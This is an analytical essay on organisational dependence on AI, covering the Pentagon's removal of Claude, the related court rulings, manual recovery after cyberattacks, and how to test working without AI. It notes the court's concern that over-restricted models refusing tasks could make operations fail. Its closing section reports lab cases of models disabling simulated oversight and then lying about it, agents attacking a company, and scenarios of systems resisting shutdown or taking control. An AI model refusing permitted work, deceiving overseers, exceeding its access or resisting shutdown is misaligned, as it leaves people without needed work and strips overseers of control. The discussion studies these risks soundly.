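The removal took a little over seven months, roughly half the time Saunders had estimated for certification alone. He may have been too pessimistic, or he may have meant replacing a complete system, not just the model inside it. The Pentagon may also have shortened its reviews, which Hegseth's January memo had made easier. No official has explained how the new models passed so quickly. If the Pentagon skipped safety checks, the removal is not evidence that such a change can be made both quickly and safely.

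### Two court rulings

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. Judge Rita Lin ruled on the first in San Francisco on 27 August, the day the six months ran out. According to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), she found that the designation was illegal retaliation for the company's public statements and that the government had denied Anthropic a fair procedure beforehand. She also wrote that the military should have wide latitude to choose which companies it works with, so even a complete victory for Anthropic might have left Claude off the Pentagon's networks.

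On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. The majority also accepted Hegseth's argument that the company's limits could endanger operations and rejected the claim of retaliation. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-restricted models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail.

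That argument assumes dependence, because a model's shutdown can make an operation fail only if the people running the operation cannot carry on without the model. The ruling offers no evidence of how likely a shutdown was, and its basis looks quite thin in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical summary. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the version of Claude it had already delivered. The court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

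The law firm asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer over unpaid bills would also be a supply-chain risk. The same question applies to OpenAI and Google, which train their own models and can change them. The Pentagon could answer that Anthropic had openly refused certain uses, while the others had reached agreements. But if the danger is that a model stops working during an operation, banning one supplier removes only a small part of it.

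On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

### Conflicting accounts of the last months

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they said about Claude | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
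| 10 September | Emil Michael | About 90% of the move was complete, all Maven work had moved "months ago", and the rest would follow by the end of the month | Vincent |
| 5 October | A department spokesperson | The department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" | MeriTalk |
| 5 October | Several people familiar with the matter | Staff were still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and it was embedded in Maven | MyJoyOnline, from the BBC |
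| 20 November | Emil Michael | The Pentagon does not use it for "war activities", supply-chain work or things Anthropic refuses to do | Freedom Bunker, from CNBC |

The first three accounts are more consistent than they seem. If a tenth of the work was still waiting to move on 10 September and Michael expected to finish by the end of the month, some staff would naturally have been using Claude in late September. The department's 5 October statement to the BBC is also compatible with staff using Claude the week before.

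Michael said that all of Maven had moved off Claude months earlier, while the BBC's sources described Claude as part of it. The BBC dated some use of Claude to the previous week but did not say outright that this use went through Maven, so its sources may have been describing an earlier arrangement. Or Palantir may have moved Maven's standard functions to other models and left Claude available for some users or older workflows. If neither is true, Michael or the BBC's sources were wrong about the system that mattered most. Publishing the dates on which each Maven workflow changed models would settle the question.

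Michael's figure of 90 percent is also hard to interpret because he did not say what he was counting. If nine out of ten systems have moved but the tenth handles half the work, the move is 90 percent complete by number of systems and 50 percent complete by workload.

Emil Michael had a strong interest in a smooth transition. He led the negotiations and had accused Amodei of having a "God complex", according to *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official leading the war* (Lazarus, 2026). In March, stressing how much the Pentagon depended on Claude helped him justify the ban. By September, while the appeals court was still considering the case, it suited him to stress how easily the Pentagon had moved on. Both claims could be true, since the point of the move was to end the dependence. But he gave no measurements for either, and his remark that Maven users liked newer versions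 of ChatGPT "a lot better" is a second-hand account from the person responsible for the change. He also said that they found Grok much faster, but speed doesn't show whether its answers were right. In March a contractor had complained to Military Times that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query, though the model may have improved since.

The anonymous sources had interests too. They include contractors, some of whom may have built products around Claude and would have to pay to rebuild them, and users who preferred it. Anonymity protects them from punishment but also prevents outsiders from checking how much they saw. Their accounts are more credible because several people told the BBC similar things, and because no one disputes that the military kept using Claude after the ban. The appeals court considered evidence that the government had kept using Claude and working with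 Anthropic, although it judged this work to be limited.

Anthropic benefits if its model looks hard to replace, but it declined to comment on the Pentagon's announcement. In March it reassured business partners that the designation was narrow, while in court it claimed billions of dollars in lost business. Both claims can be true, because customers may avoid a company even when the law does not require it.

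Lauren Kahn told the BBC that the delay showed these models are "not just plug and play". She is one of the better sources because she is a named expert with no obvious stake in either company, and her view fits what officials and contractors had predicted in March. But she based it on how long the removal took, and it took that long partly because some people were waiting for a settlement.

In November, an interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, and he listed things it was not using Claude for. This left open whether it still had other uses, though the October statement had made no exceptions. Cyber defence is one possibility. In May, Michael had called Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and fixing software flaws, "a separate national security moment" which the whole government was handling, and one of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon staff used Mythos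 models throughout the dispute. Nobody has confirmed this, and Michael may have answered loosely on live television.

### What the removal tested

The Pentagon ended most or all of its dependence on Anthropic as a supplier in about seven months, during a war and while some of its own staff stalled. It missed its deadline by less than six weeks. This is encouraging for an organisation that fears it can never leave its AI supplier.

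However, Claude kept working throughout the removal. Staff could move one workflow at a time, check that the new model handled it, and keep using Claude where a replacement wasn't ready. They couldn't have done that in an outage. If Anthropic had cut off access on the day of the ban, the military would have entered the war with Iran without a language model on its classified networks. Michael feared a loss like that in January, and we can't tell from an orderly removal how it would have turned out.

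The Pentagon could nearly replace Claude in six months, but it probably could not have replaced it at all overnight, because no other model was approved for the same networks. It now has several approved models, so losing any one should be much less serious, provided that Maven's workflows run properly on more than one.

Officials' claims of little disruption remain unproven. To support them, the Pentagon would have to compare, before and after the change, how long analysts took to prepare a brief, how many briefs they finished and how many errors reviewers found. It has published no such figures, and the contractors who predicted serious losses have not produced any either. Continued operations are weak evidence for the officials' claims, because Claude was still supporting some of those operations.

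The case provides even less evidence about functional dependence, the need for some AI system regardless of who supplies it. When the Pentagon removed Claude, ChatGPT and other models replaced it, so most analysts never had to work without AI. The BBC's sources regarded Claude as critical for sorting through vast amounts of information. If they are right, that work may now depend just as heavily on the replacements.

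The staff who went back to Excel are the only people in these accounts who clearly did a task without a language model. Their work shows that some of the older skills still existed in March 2026, little more than a year after Claude reached the classified networks. But the only evidence is one remark by an unnamed official, who did not say how much longer the queries took by hand or how many the staff had to leave undone.

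## Keeping and testing the ability to work without AI

The Pentagon chose when to remove Claude, but three Ukrainian electricity companies and the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro had no choice when attackers disabled their computers. None of these companies lost an AI system, but their experience shows what people need to keep working without their usual software and what they lose by doing so.

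### Switching by hand in Ukraine

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers took over the operators' screens at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) by SANS, which trains security specialists, and E-ISAC, which shares warnings among North American electricity companies. SANS and E-ISAC counted at least 27 affected substations but thought the true number was higher. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a US programme on the security of industrial control systems, puts the number at over 50.

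The attackers also tried to stop the companies from restoring power. They sabotaged the devices that carry commands to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even with working computers. They wiped computers and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes how they also cut off the backup power at one control centre, which left the staff unable to see the state of their network.

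Field crews went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. All services were back within three to six hours, according to an early analysis by SANS. One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, had lost 30 substations and reconnected its 80,000 affected customers in about three and a half hours.

The crews could do this partly because the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, as E&E News reports, and partly because the crews knew how to use them. BRINK's *Utilities Cybersecurity* says Ukraine was lucky to have kept the knowledge and manpower to return to manual work, and that companies that have used modern control systems for longer would find it harder. SANS gives a similar warning. Both warnings are expert judgements, since nobody has seen a highly automated company go through the same attack.

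After power was restored, the worst-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks, Sobczak and Behr report, and Kyivoblenergo had to throw away a newly installed control system. Manual work on this scale takes many people. For example, keeping one person at each of 50 substations around the clock would require 210 employees working 40 hours a week.

The companies were also lucky that the weather was unusually mild for December, that hospitals had generators, and that many residents were used to power cuts. Six hours without electricity could have killed people in a hard frost.

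Some American utilities have concluded that they should keep old equipment. Kauffman's *The ‘MacGyver Project’* describes an industry effort to work out how to run the grid without its digital systems, which includes preserving manual switch handles. These handles are useful only if someone can reach them and knows when and which way to turn them.

### Norsk Hydro's uneven recovery

On 19 March 2019 an attack encrypted computers across Norsk Hydro's worldwide operations. Hydro says four of its five business areas, including those that produce primary metal and energy, kept production close to normal by using manual procedures, which took far more work. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, had the most trouble. A week later most of it was running at 70 to 80 percent, but its Building Systems unit was almost at a standstill, according to Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M*.

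After the attack, output across Hydro's units ranged from near normal to almost none in Building Systems. Hydro does not explain why Building Systems did so much worse. An average for the whole company would have hidden that unit's stoppage, so organisations need to examine their functions separately.

Hydro estimates the total cost at about 800 million Norwegian kroner, including 300 to 350 million in the first full week. BTW Media reports that the company's 2019 accounts gave a somewhat lower total, mostly for lost production and trouble handling orders, and that Hydro recorded 712 million kroner in insurance compensation. The insurance covered most of Hydro's loss, but customers still had to wait for aluminium.

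### Programmers who avoided working without AI

There is much less evidence about people who lose access to AI. The study of ChatGPT outages by Cheng, Lin and Zhao measured financial trading, not whether work went undone. METR's second trial of programmers, which began in August 2025, is a more direct source.

METR (2026) paid 57 programmers $50 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. In surveys, 30 to 50 percent said they had left some tasks off their lists because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

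This does not prove that the programmers were dependent. Half of them had at least ten years' experience, so they could probably have done much of the work without AI. They were also free to leave a task off the list, and METR paid them less than the $150 an hour it had paid in its first trial, which gave them less reason to put up with slow work. METR thinks the main cause was that programmers now expected more from AI. Still, if a job does take ten times as long by hand, a team that must finish several a day could not keep up without AI. But the 20-hour figure is one programmer's estimate, and METR warns that such estimates can be quite unreliable.

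The missing tasks made METR's measurements unreliable. Programmers new to the research took an estimated 4 percent less time with AI, and those from the first trial took 18 percent less, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR believes AI saves more time than these estimates indicate, because programmers withheld the tasks on which it would have helped most.

A manager who tests how staff work without AI could be misled in the same way. Suppose a team has ten tasks that each take two hours with AI. Without it, six would take 10 percent longer and four would take 20 hours each. If the staff choose the test tasks and leave out those four, the manager will conclude that losing AI adds 10 percent to the workload, but all ten tasks would take about 93 hours instead of 20. The manager should therefore choose the tasks and record any that staff postpone until the AI is back.

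### Regular practice

People can preserve a skill by using it. In Park and colleagues' simulation of skill loss, people who had to do 20 percent of tasks without AI kept 92 percent more skill than those who did not. Occasional AI failures also helped by forcing people to practise. These results come from the model's assumptions, and a large percentage gain can still leave people with little skill. For example, people who would otherwise have ended at 0.16 on the model's scale would end at only 0.31.

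A 20 percent rule would also be expensive. The grid company's planning desk would have to write 12 of its 60 daily plans by hand, which would take 24 hours at two hours each. The other 48, at 32 minutes each with AI, would take nearly 26 hours. The desk would need more than six planners instead of four, so the company would lose much of its saving in staff.

Having each planner work without AI one day a month would reduce the desk's output much less, by 44 plans a month or about 3.5 percent. Nobody knows whether that is enough practice to keep planners competent, and it may be enough for a veteran but not for a newcomer who has never learned to write a plan. The company could start with that amount, test the planners' unaided work and adjust.

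If managers have staff practise only on quiet days and with simple plans, the staff will stay good only at work they could have done anyway. Planners also need to practise on difficult cases, which the company can take from past storms and equipment failures without putting a repair crew at risk.

### Backups, exit plans and official guidance

A backup system can replace some of this practice if it does not share the main system's suppliers or data centres and cannot be reached through the same network. In Ukraine, the attackers could use a backup power supply against one company because the supply was connected to a network they had already entered. The planning desk would also need copies of its network diagrams on paper or on a separate computer.

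The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to prepare for the loss of a supplier. They must have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical or important functions, test and periodically review those plans, and identify another supplier or a way to bring the service in-house.

This requirement mainly addresses dependence on a supplier. A bank could meet it by moving its work from one AI model to another, and still be unable to do that work without AI. Exits also usually happen in stages while the old service keeps running, as at the Pentagon, so a bank that has planned for a six-month transition may not be prepared for a sudden outage.

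Guidance for infrastructure operators deals more directly with the loss of AI itself. CISA, the US agency for infrastructure security, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with other American agencies and their counterparts in six countries. The guidance covers the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and breakers, and warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

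CISA advises operators to make sure any process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual work. It recommends setting thresholds for going back, such as a minimum accuracy, and adding instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI to emergency procedures. It also advises operators to negotiate contracts that let them switch off AI features in equipment they buy, and to ask whether the equipment works without a constant internet connection. To keep staff competent, CISA suggests training them to check the AI's output against other sources, such as a temperature sensor or their own senses.

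This advice is sound but voluntary, and it doesn't specify how often staff should work without AI. CISA also expects human oversight to keep people trained for emergencies, which seems optimistic where oversight means approving what the AI proposes. A water operator who accepts the AI's pumping schedule every night for five years gets very little practice at making one.

### How to run a withdrawal test

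In a withdrawal test, an organisation works without its AI system for a planned period and measures its own performance. At the planning desk, the company would first define success in writing as getting back to at least 30 plans a day within two days. Setting these figures in advance stops managers from lowering the standard after seeing the result.

The company then decides what to switch off. If it switches off only one supplier's model, it learns whether another supplier's model can take over. To learn whether the desk can work without AI, it has to remove every AI tool, including any chatbot that planners use on their phones. It should also cut off anything that would fail along with the AI, such as diagrams stored in the same cloud.

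The test has to last longer than the two days allowed for recovery. A full working week would show whether planners slow down as they tire and the backlog grows. The Ukrainian crews restored power within hours but then had to work by hand for months, and being able to do the first did not guarantee they could do the second. A short test can also go well just because conditions stayed the same. SANS points out that a local grid generally keeps supplying power when its control system fails, as long as nothing else changes, so an hour without the system on a quiet night would reveal little about how well operators would cope in a storm.

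An announced test is safer, but staff can prepare for it by finishing urgent plans early or cancelling leave. An unannounced test also shows how long they take to notice that the AI is unavailable and find the old instructions. The company could begin with one planner on an announced day, then test the whole desk. If that goes well, it could tell staff the month of the next test but not the day.

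During the test, the company should count finished plans, late plans and tasks that staff put off. It should also check quality, because METR's programmers said that the quality of their work sometimes differed with and without AI. An experienced planner from another team should review a sample of the plans without knowing which ones AI had drafted. Before the test, the company should ask the planners and their managers how many plans they expect to complete. If they predict 35 and the planners complete 16, the company can't rely on their judgement of what they could do without AI.

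The test also needs a rule for when to bring the AI back and who decides. The company might end the test if a plan for a hospital's power supply is an hour late, or if a checker finds an error that could have injured someone. The shift supervisor should be able to stop the test without asking the manager who wants it to succeed. The AI can keep drafting plans out of the planners' sight, so that a usable draft is ready if the test stops.

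Even a smooth test would disrupt operations. With only 16 plans a day, the desk would fall 220 behind in a week, so the company would have to schedule less work. But it would get its main answer on the first day, because 16 plans is too far short of 30 to need statistical analysis. The company could then hire enough planners to write 30 plans by hand, which would take eight. It could instead set up a backup, or decide which 16 plans matter most and let the others wait.

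### How many cases a test needs

A modest loss of skill is much harder to detect than a large fall in output. For example, the rate at which Polish doctors found growths may have fallen from 28.4 to 22.4 percent of examinations, and detecting a decline of that size takes a lot of data.

Researchers usually want a test with 80 percent power, which means that it would detect a real change of the expected size four times out of five. They also usually work at the 5 percent level, which means that if nothing had changed, the test would wrongly report a difference one time in 20. For two periods with the same number of cases, the number needed in each is about

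n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and p̄ is their average. 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and 0.842 from the 80 percent power. With rates of 0.284 and 0.224, the numerator is about 2.97 and the denominator is 0.0036, which gives about 825 cases in each period. The Polish study had 795 cases in one period and 648 in the other.

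The bottom of the fraction is the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases.

| Change the test should detect | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 10% of planted errors, down from 40% | 32 |
| Doctors find growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% | 825 |
| Doctors find growths in 25.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% | 3,430 |
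| Dangerous errors occur in 2 plans per 1,000, up from 1 | 23,500 |

At 16 handwritten plans a day, the planning desk would need more than ten weeks to produce 825 and nearly six years to produce 23,500. A week's test could not show whether its planners' rate of dangerous errors had doubled. A test with planted errors needs far fewer cases, because the company knows where the errors are and can choose how many to include. Several companies could also combine their results if they tested the same kind of work in the same way.

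A larger sample does not fix an unfair comparison. The Polish doctors had a heavier workload in the second period, and even 10,000 examinations would not have separated the effect of workload from the effect of AI. An organisation that does some work without AI all year can avoid part of this problem by choosing the days without AI at random, so that busy periods and difficult cases are likely to occur both with and without AI.

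### Work that people cannot take over

A serious objection is that people could never do some of the work AI does. If the Pentagon switched off Maven, 50 analysts each reading 300 pages a day would cover 15,000 pages, compared with the 6 million the system reportedly processes daily. Practice would not close that gap, and a withdrawal test would only confirm it.

The organisation can still decide what it would do instead, such as offering a reduced service, and test that plan. Those 50 analysts might read only the reports on troops in immediate danger, and a test would show whether they could find the right 15,000 pages in time. A bank that lost its AI system for spotting fraud could delay large payments until staff had checked them and let small ones through. Customers would wait longer and some fraud would succeed, but the bank could decide in advance how much of each it would accept.

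Another fallback is a simpler program with fixed rules, which may do the job less well but can work at the same speed and fail for different reasons. CISA lists both conventional automation and manual work as fallbacks. The organisation has to keep this program up to date and switch to it from time to time, or it may discover during an emergency that the program no longer works with the rest of its equipment.

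If neither is good enough, the organisation can decide not to adopt the AI. CISA tells operators to first consider whether established technology would meet their needs, and says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for physical equipment. But refusing AI also means giving up its benefits. For example, a water company's AI might find leaks that its staff never could. Without the AI, those leaks would never be found, and if it were adopted and later failed, the company would only return to its original position.

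The case against adoption is stronger when losing the system would leave people worse off than if they had never had it. That could happen if the water company closed a reservoir because the AI had reduced leaks. During an outage, the company would have its old leaks again and less water than before it adopted the AI. It can avoid this by keeping the reservoir until it has tested how it would manage without the AI, because it will have far fewer options once it has sold the land for housing.

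## Whether dependence could end in loss of control

A water company that has sold its reservoir can still build another, and its customers can still press it to do so. Some researchers fear that growing reliance on AI could one day leave whole societies unable to correct a mistake in this way. Hendrycks and colleagues think people could lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each saving time or money.

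Loss of control here means more than a manager who hesitates to switch off a useful tool. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. The argument that dependence could lead there has five premises:

1. Organisations keep handing work to AI because each step pays.
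2. People lose the ability to do that work, and other fallbacks disappear too.
3. Nobody notices the decline in time to reverse it.
4. Switching the systems off becomes too costly.
5. The systems then act against people's interests, or somebody uses them to do so.

If only the first four steps happened, a society might be no worse off than one that can't do without electricity. The harm begins with the fifth. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step in such a chain does not automatically support the next, so even perfect proof that doctors lose skill would not show whether AI will turn against anyone.

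### Whether organisations keep delegating

Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to start with emails and administrative tasks, then take on complex projects, and finally run departments and supply chains too large for any person to manage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why managers might keep handing work to AI. An expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers pay taxes and social contributions on wages and must follow rules on pay and safety, but few such taxes or rules apply when they use AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't.

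There is good evidence that individual steps toward relying on AI often bring benefits. Bengio and colleagues report that most experiments in real workplaces found productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent. The share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30 percent in December 2024 to 46 percent by mid-2025. But these workers may use AI for only a few of their tasks. The premise also requires managers to hand over decisions, and these figures don't show that happening.

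The best-known case against this premise is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change their rules, training and ways of working before they can use it for anything important. This change is slowest where mistakes can kill people, and in the meantime people can develop controls. Overseeing AI may also become a large part of human work. Bengio and colleagues also list obstacles that may slow adoption, including cost and the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems.

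Slow adoption gives organisations time to preserve skills and test fallbacks, but they may not use that time, as happened with satellite navigation, which spread over decades. A slow average rate of adoption can also hide fast change in particular places, such as Maven's spread through the US military's commands.

Not every organisation faces competitive pressure. A water company is usually a local monopoly, so if it gives up its fallbacks, it will probably do so to save money, and a regulator can stop it.

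### Whether people lose the ability without noticing

Skills can decline before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it, and employers have less reason to teach it. Suppose it takes three years to learn to write switching plans by hand, and trainees expect AI to write them all within five. Few will bother to learn, and if the AI turns out to need experienced planners to check it, the grid company won't find enough of them.

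Employment figures are consistent with this idea but don't establish it. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which employment fell among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI but held steady or grew among their older colleagues. Firms may be training fewer newcomers because of AI, or they may have cut junior jobs for other reasons. Direct tests of skill are also inconclusive, since the Polish doctors seemed to get worse at colonoscopy without AI and the Norwegian ones did not.

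People miss many of an AI system's individual errors. But the argument that dependence could end in loss of control assumes they would also miss a much bigger problem, that staff could no longer do the work without AI, for years and in nearly every organisation that matters. Insurers, auditors, unions and safety regulators all have reasons to ask who could still do the work by hand, and every outage tests whether anyone can.

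But the people overseeing AI may come to rely on it themselves. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI decisions may become too complex for people to review without more AI. People could also miss the change if output and incomes keep rising while they have less and less say over what the economy produces. A short outage is a weak test of whether they could manage without AI.

Bengio and colleagues report a concern that weaker decision-making skills could leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, and that many small losses of autonomy could add up to affect society as a whole. They call these possibilities "highly speculative" and say that researchers lack methods for detecting or measuring such effects. Without a measure, nobody can confirm or rule out a general decline.

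### Irreversible entanglement

Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase "irreversible entanglement" for the point at which people can no longer separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse. By then people have lost the skills they would need to take over, and shutting the AI off would do more and more harm. A government couldn't remove AI from its armed forces either, because they would be no match for an enemy that still had it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm, but they give no measurements.

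A calculation shows what "too costly" could mean. Suppose an AI system runs a region's power network. Switching it off would cost £2 billion, and leaving it on would cost £50 billion if it had a dangerous fault. An operator minimising expected cost would switch it off if the chance of a fault was above 4 percent (2 ÷ 50). If the region then closed its manual control rooms and the cost of switching off rose to £20 billion, the threshold would rise to 40 percent. If the cost rose to £60 billion, the operator would leave the system on even if the fault was certain.

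Dependence therefore means that people need more evidence before they act. But if the fault could kill millions, the people in charge would shut the system down at almost any economic cost, unless they doubted the danger, could not agree about it, or expected the shutdown itself to kill a great many people.

Sceptics also have a good reply in the comparison with power grids. No modern country could comfortably go a month without electricity, yet engineers replace power stations, regulators set prices and governments change energy policy. People control the grid by altering it while it runs, without ever having to switch it all off. The Pentagon did something similar with Claude, moving tasks to other models one at a time while Claude kept working.

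Altering AI in this way could be harder. Engineers know what an electrical transformer does, but Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers often can't trace how a language model gets from a particular input to its output. This is another reason to keep simpler systems as fallbacks. An organisation that does so can avoid entanglement even if it uses AI every day.

### A lasting accident

AI could do great harm without anyone intending it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. Traders had spent years moving to high-speed algorithms. Then one very large sell order set off further selling by the algorithms. In less than half an hour, American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded.

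The quick recovery also makes this a weak precedent. For an accident to end in a lasting loss of control, it would have to disable many essential services at once, outlast stored supplies, and leave too few people able to make repairs. In Ukraine, crews restored power by hand within six hours. A country whose crews had forgotten how to do this would fare far worse, especially if its water, telephones and fuel pumps relied on the same AI supplier.

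Even so, society would probably recover eventually. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a civilisation-scale catastrophe need not be permanent, since people live in many places and some could adapt and rebuild. Shared technical faults have already stopped airlines and hospitals, which makes a large accident the most plausible of the feared outcomes, but nothing in those cases suggests that society would be unable to recover.

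### A misaligned system that nobody can afford to stop

A misaligned AI system is one that tends to act against the intentions of its developers or users. It could be more dangerous than an ordinary fault because it might resist attempts to stop it. Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for losing control to such a system. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to do so, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity.

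Dependence mainly gives an AI system the opportunity to cause a loss of control. A system that runs a power network has a more critical job than one that answers customers' questions, and it usually has more access to equipment and more permission to act. But its ability and inclination to deceive people come from how developers build and train it, not from the job it is given.

Much of the evidence on what AI models can do and tend to do comes from laboratories. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because AI agents still failed at long tasks.

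Some of the evidence behind that judgement is already out of date. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, meaning that it succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. These developments make it harder to dismiss the danger as confined to laboratories, but they don't show that an AI system could hold out against a determined effort to shut it down.

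Dependence would make it harder to respond. OpenAI could pause much of its research without cutting off customers, but pausing agents that ran hospitals or power networks would itself put people at risk.

Experts disagree about how likely such an outcome is. According to Bengio and colleagues, some consider human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

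G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the capability of AI systems at time t, and C_control is people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap between them widens. But neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a widening gap may still be safe if the safeguards have enough margin, and that a gap that isn't growing may already be dangerous.

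AI can also harm people while doing exactly what its owner wants. A government that ran its police, courts and benefits with AI could cut off an opponent's income and watch who complained. Citizens who couldn't manage without those services would struggle to resist the government. Because the AI would already be aligned with its owner, better alignment research would not help the citizens.

### Institutions that no longer need people

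Kulveit and colleagues describe an outcome with no accident, rebellion or plot. Institutions come to need people less, and so they serve them less. The argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
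3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. These systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI may be better at earning those rewards.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a rich industry spends its money on changing the law.
6. If the systems drift away from human interests together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and in the worst case unable to meet their basic needs.

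The argument rests mostly on the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work. Governments need taxpayers, skilled workers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged them to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Companies need people as workers and customers. About 60 percent of America's national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI did the work, most people would lose the wages that give them a say in what companies produce.

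The main real-world support is a comparison with rentier states, which live largely off oil or similar income. These states need less tax from their citizens, so they can give them less attention, and they can use the income to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state living off taxes on AI profits could behave the same way.

Oil money doesn't always have this effect. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a secure democracy. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. People can evidently keep their influence through votes, laws and family ties when nobody needs their labour. A defender of the argument could reply that Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and that pensioners live among workers whom the state does need. No historical case can settle this, because no state has ever been able to do without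 nearly all of its people's work.

Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would only move the problem, because people who lived on state payments would lose power to the state. Owning shares might not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. They expect legal limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps because companies would profit from getting round them. Still, they believe people can intervene now, and suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes.

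This outcome depends more on whether institutions still need people than on how much people rely on AI. The planning desk can't keep up without its AI, but it still needs its four planners. For people to lose their influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI would have to replace human labour almost everywhere, probably including most soldiers, police and officials. National figures do not yet show this happening. Studies from Denmark and the United States, which Bengio and colleagues cite, found no clear link between AI and overall employment.

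The loss would also have to be permanent to count as the catastrophe Kulveit and colleagues fear. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who have delegated much may still have the right to decide, other options, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A parliament that let AI draft its laws for 20 years could still vote to stop. Its members might find the laws too complicated to write without AI, but they could start with simpler ones.

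### Resistance and uneven change

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out the social processes that could interrupt them. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who lose their livelihoods tend to fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, writers have used strikes and collective bargaining to demand rules on AI.

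Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States, which relies more on voluntary measures, and the Chinese government tightly controls both companies and public debate. If people lost influence in one of these places, the loss need not spread to the others, in which case people elsewhere could see what had gone wrong and might still be able to help.

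He is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues about resistance. They do discuss revolt, and argue that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early. But they say much less about the years before any state has such powers, when resistance would be most likely to succeed.

Resistance has limits too, and Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also expects people whose jobs come to rely on AI to defend it, and they may oppose any attempt to cut back. People usually protest about losses they can see. The textile workers knew what the new looms were doing to their trade, but few households will protest because their water company's staff can no longer plan pumping by hand. Public anger is therefore more likely to slow mass unemployment than the unnoticed loss of fallbacks.

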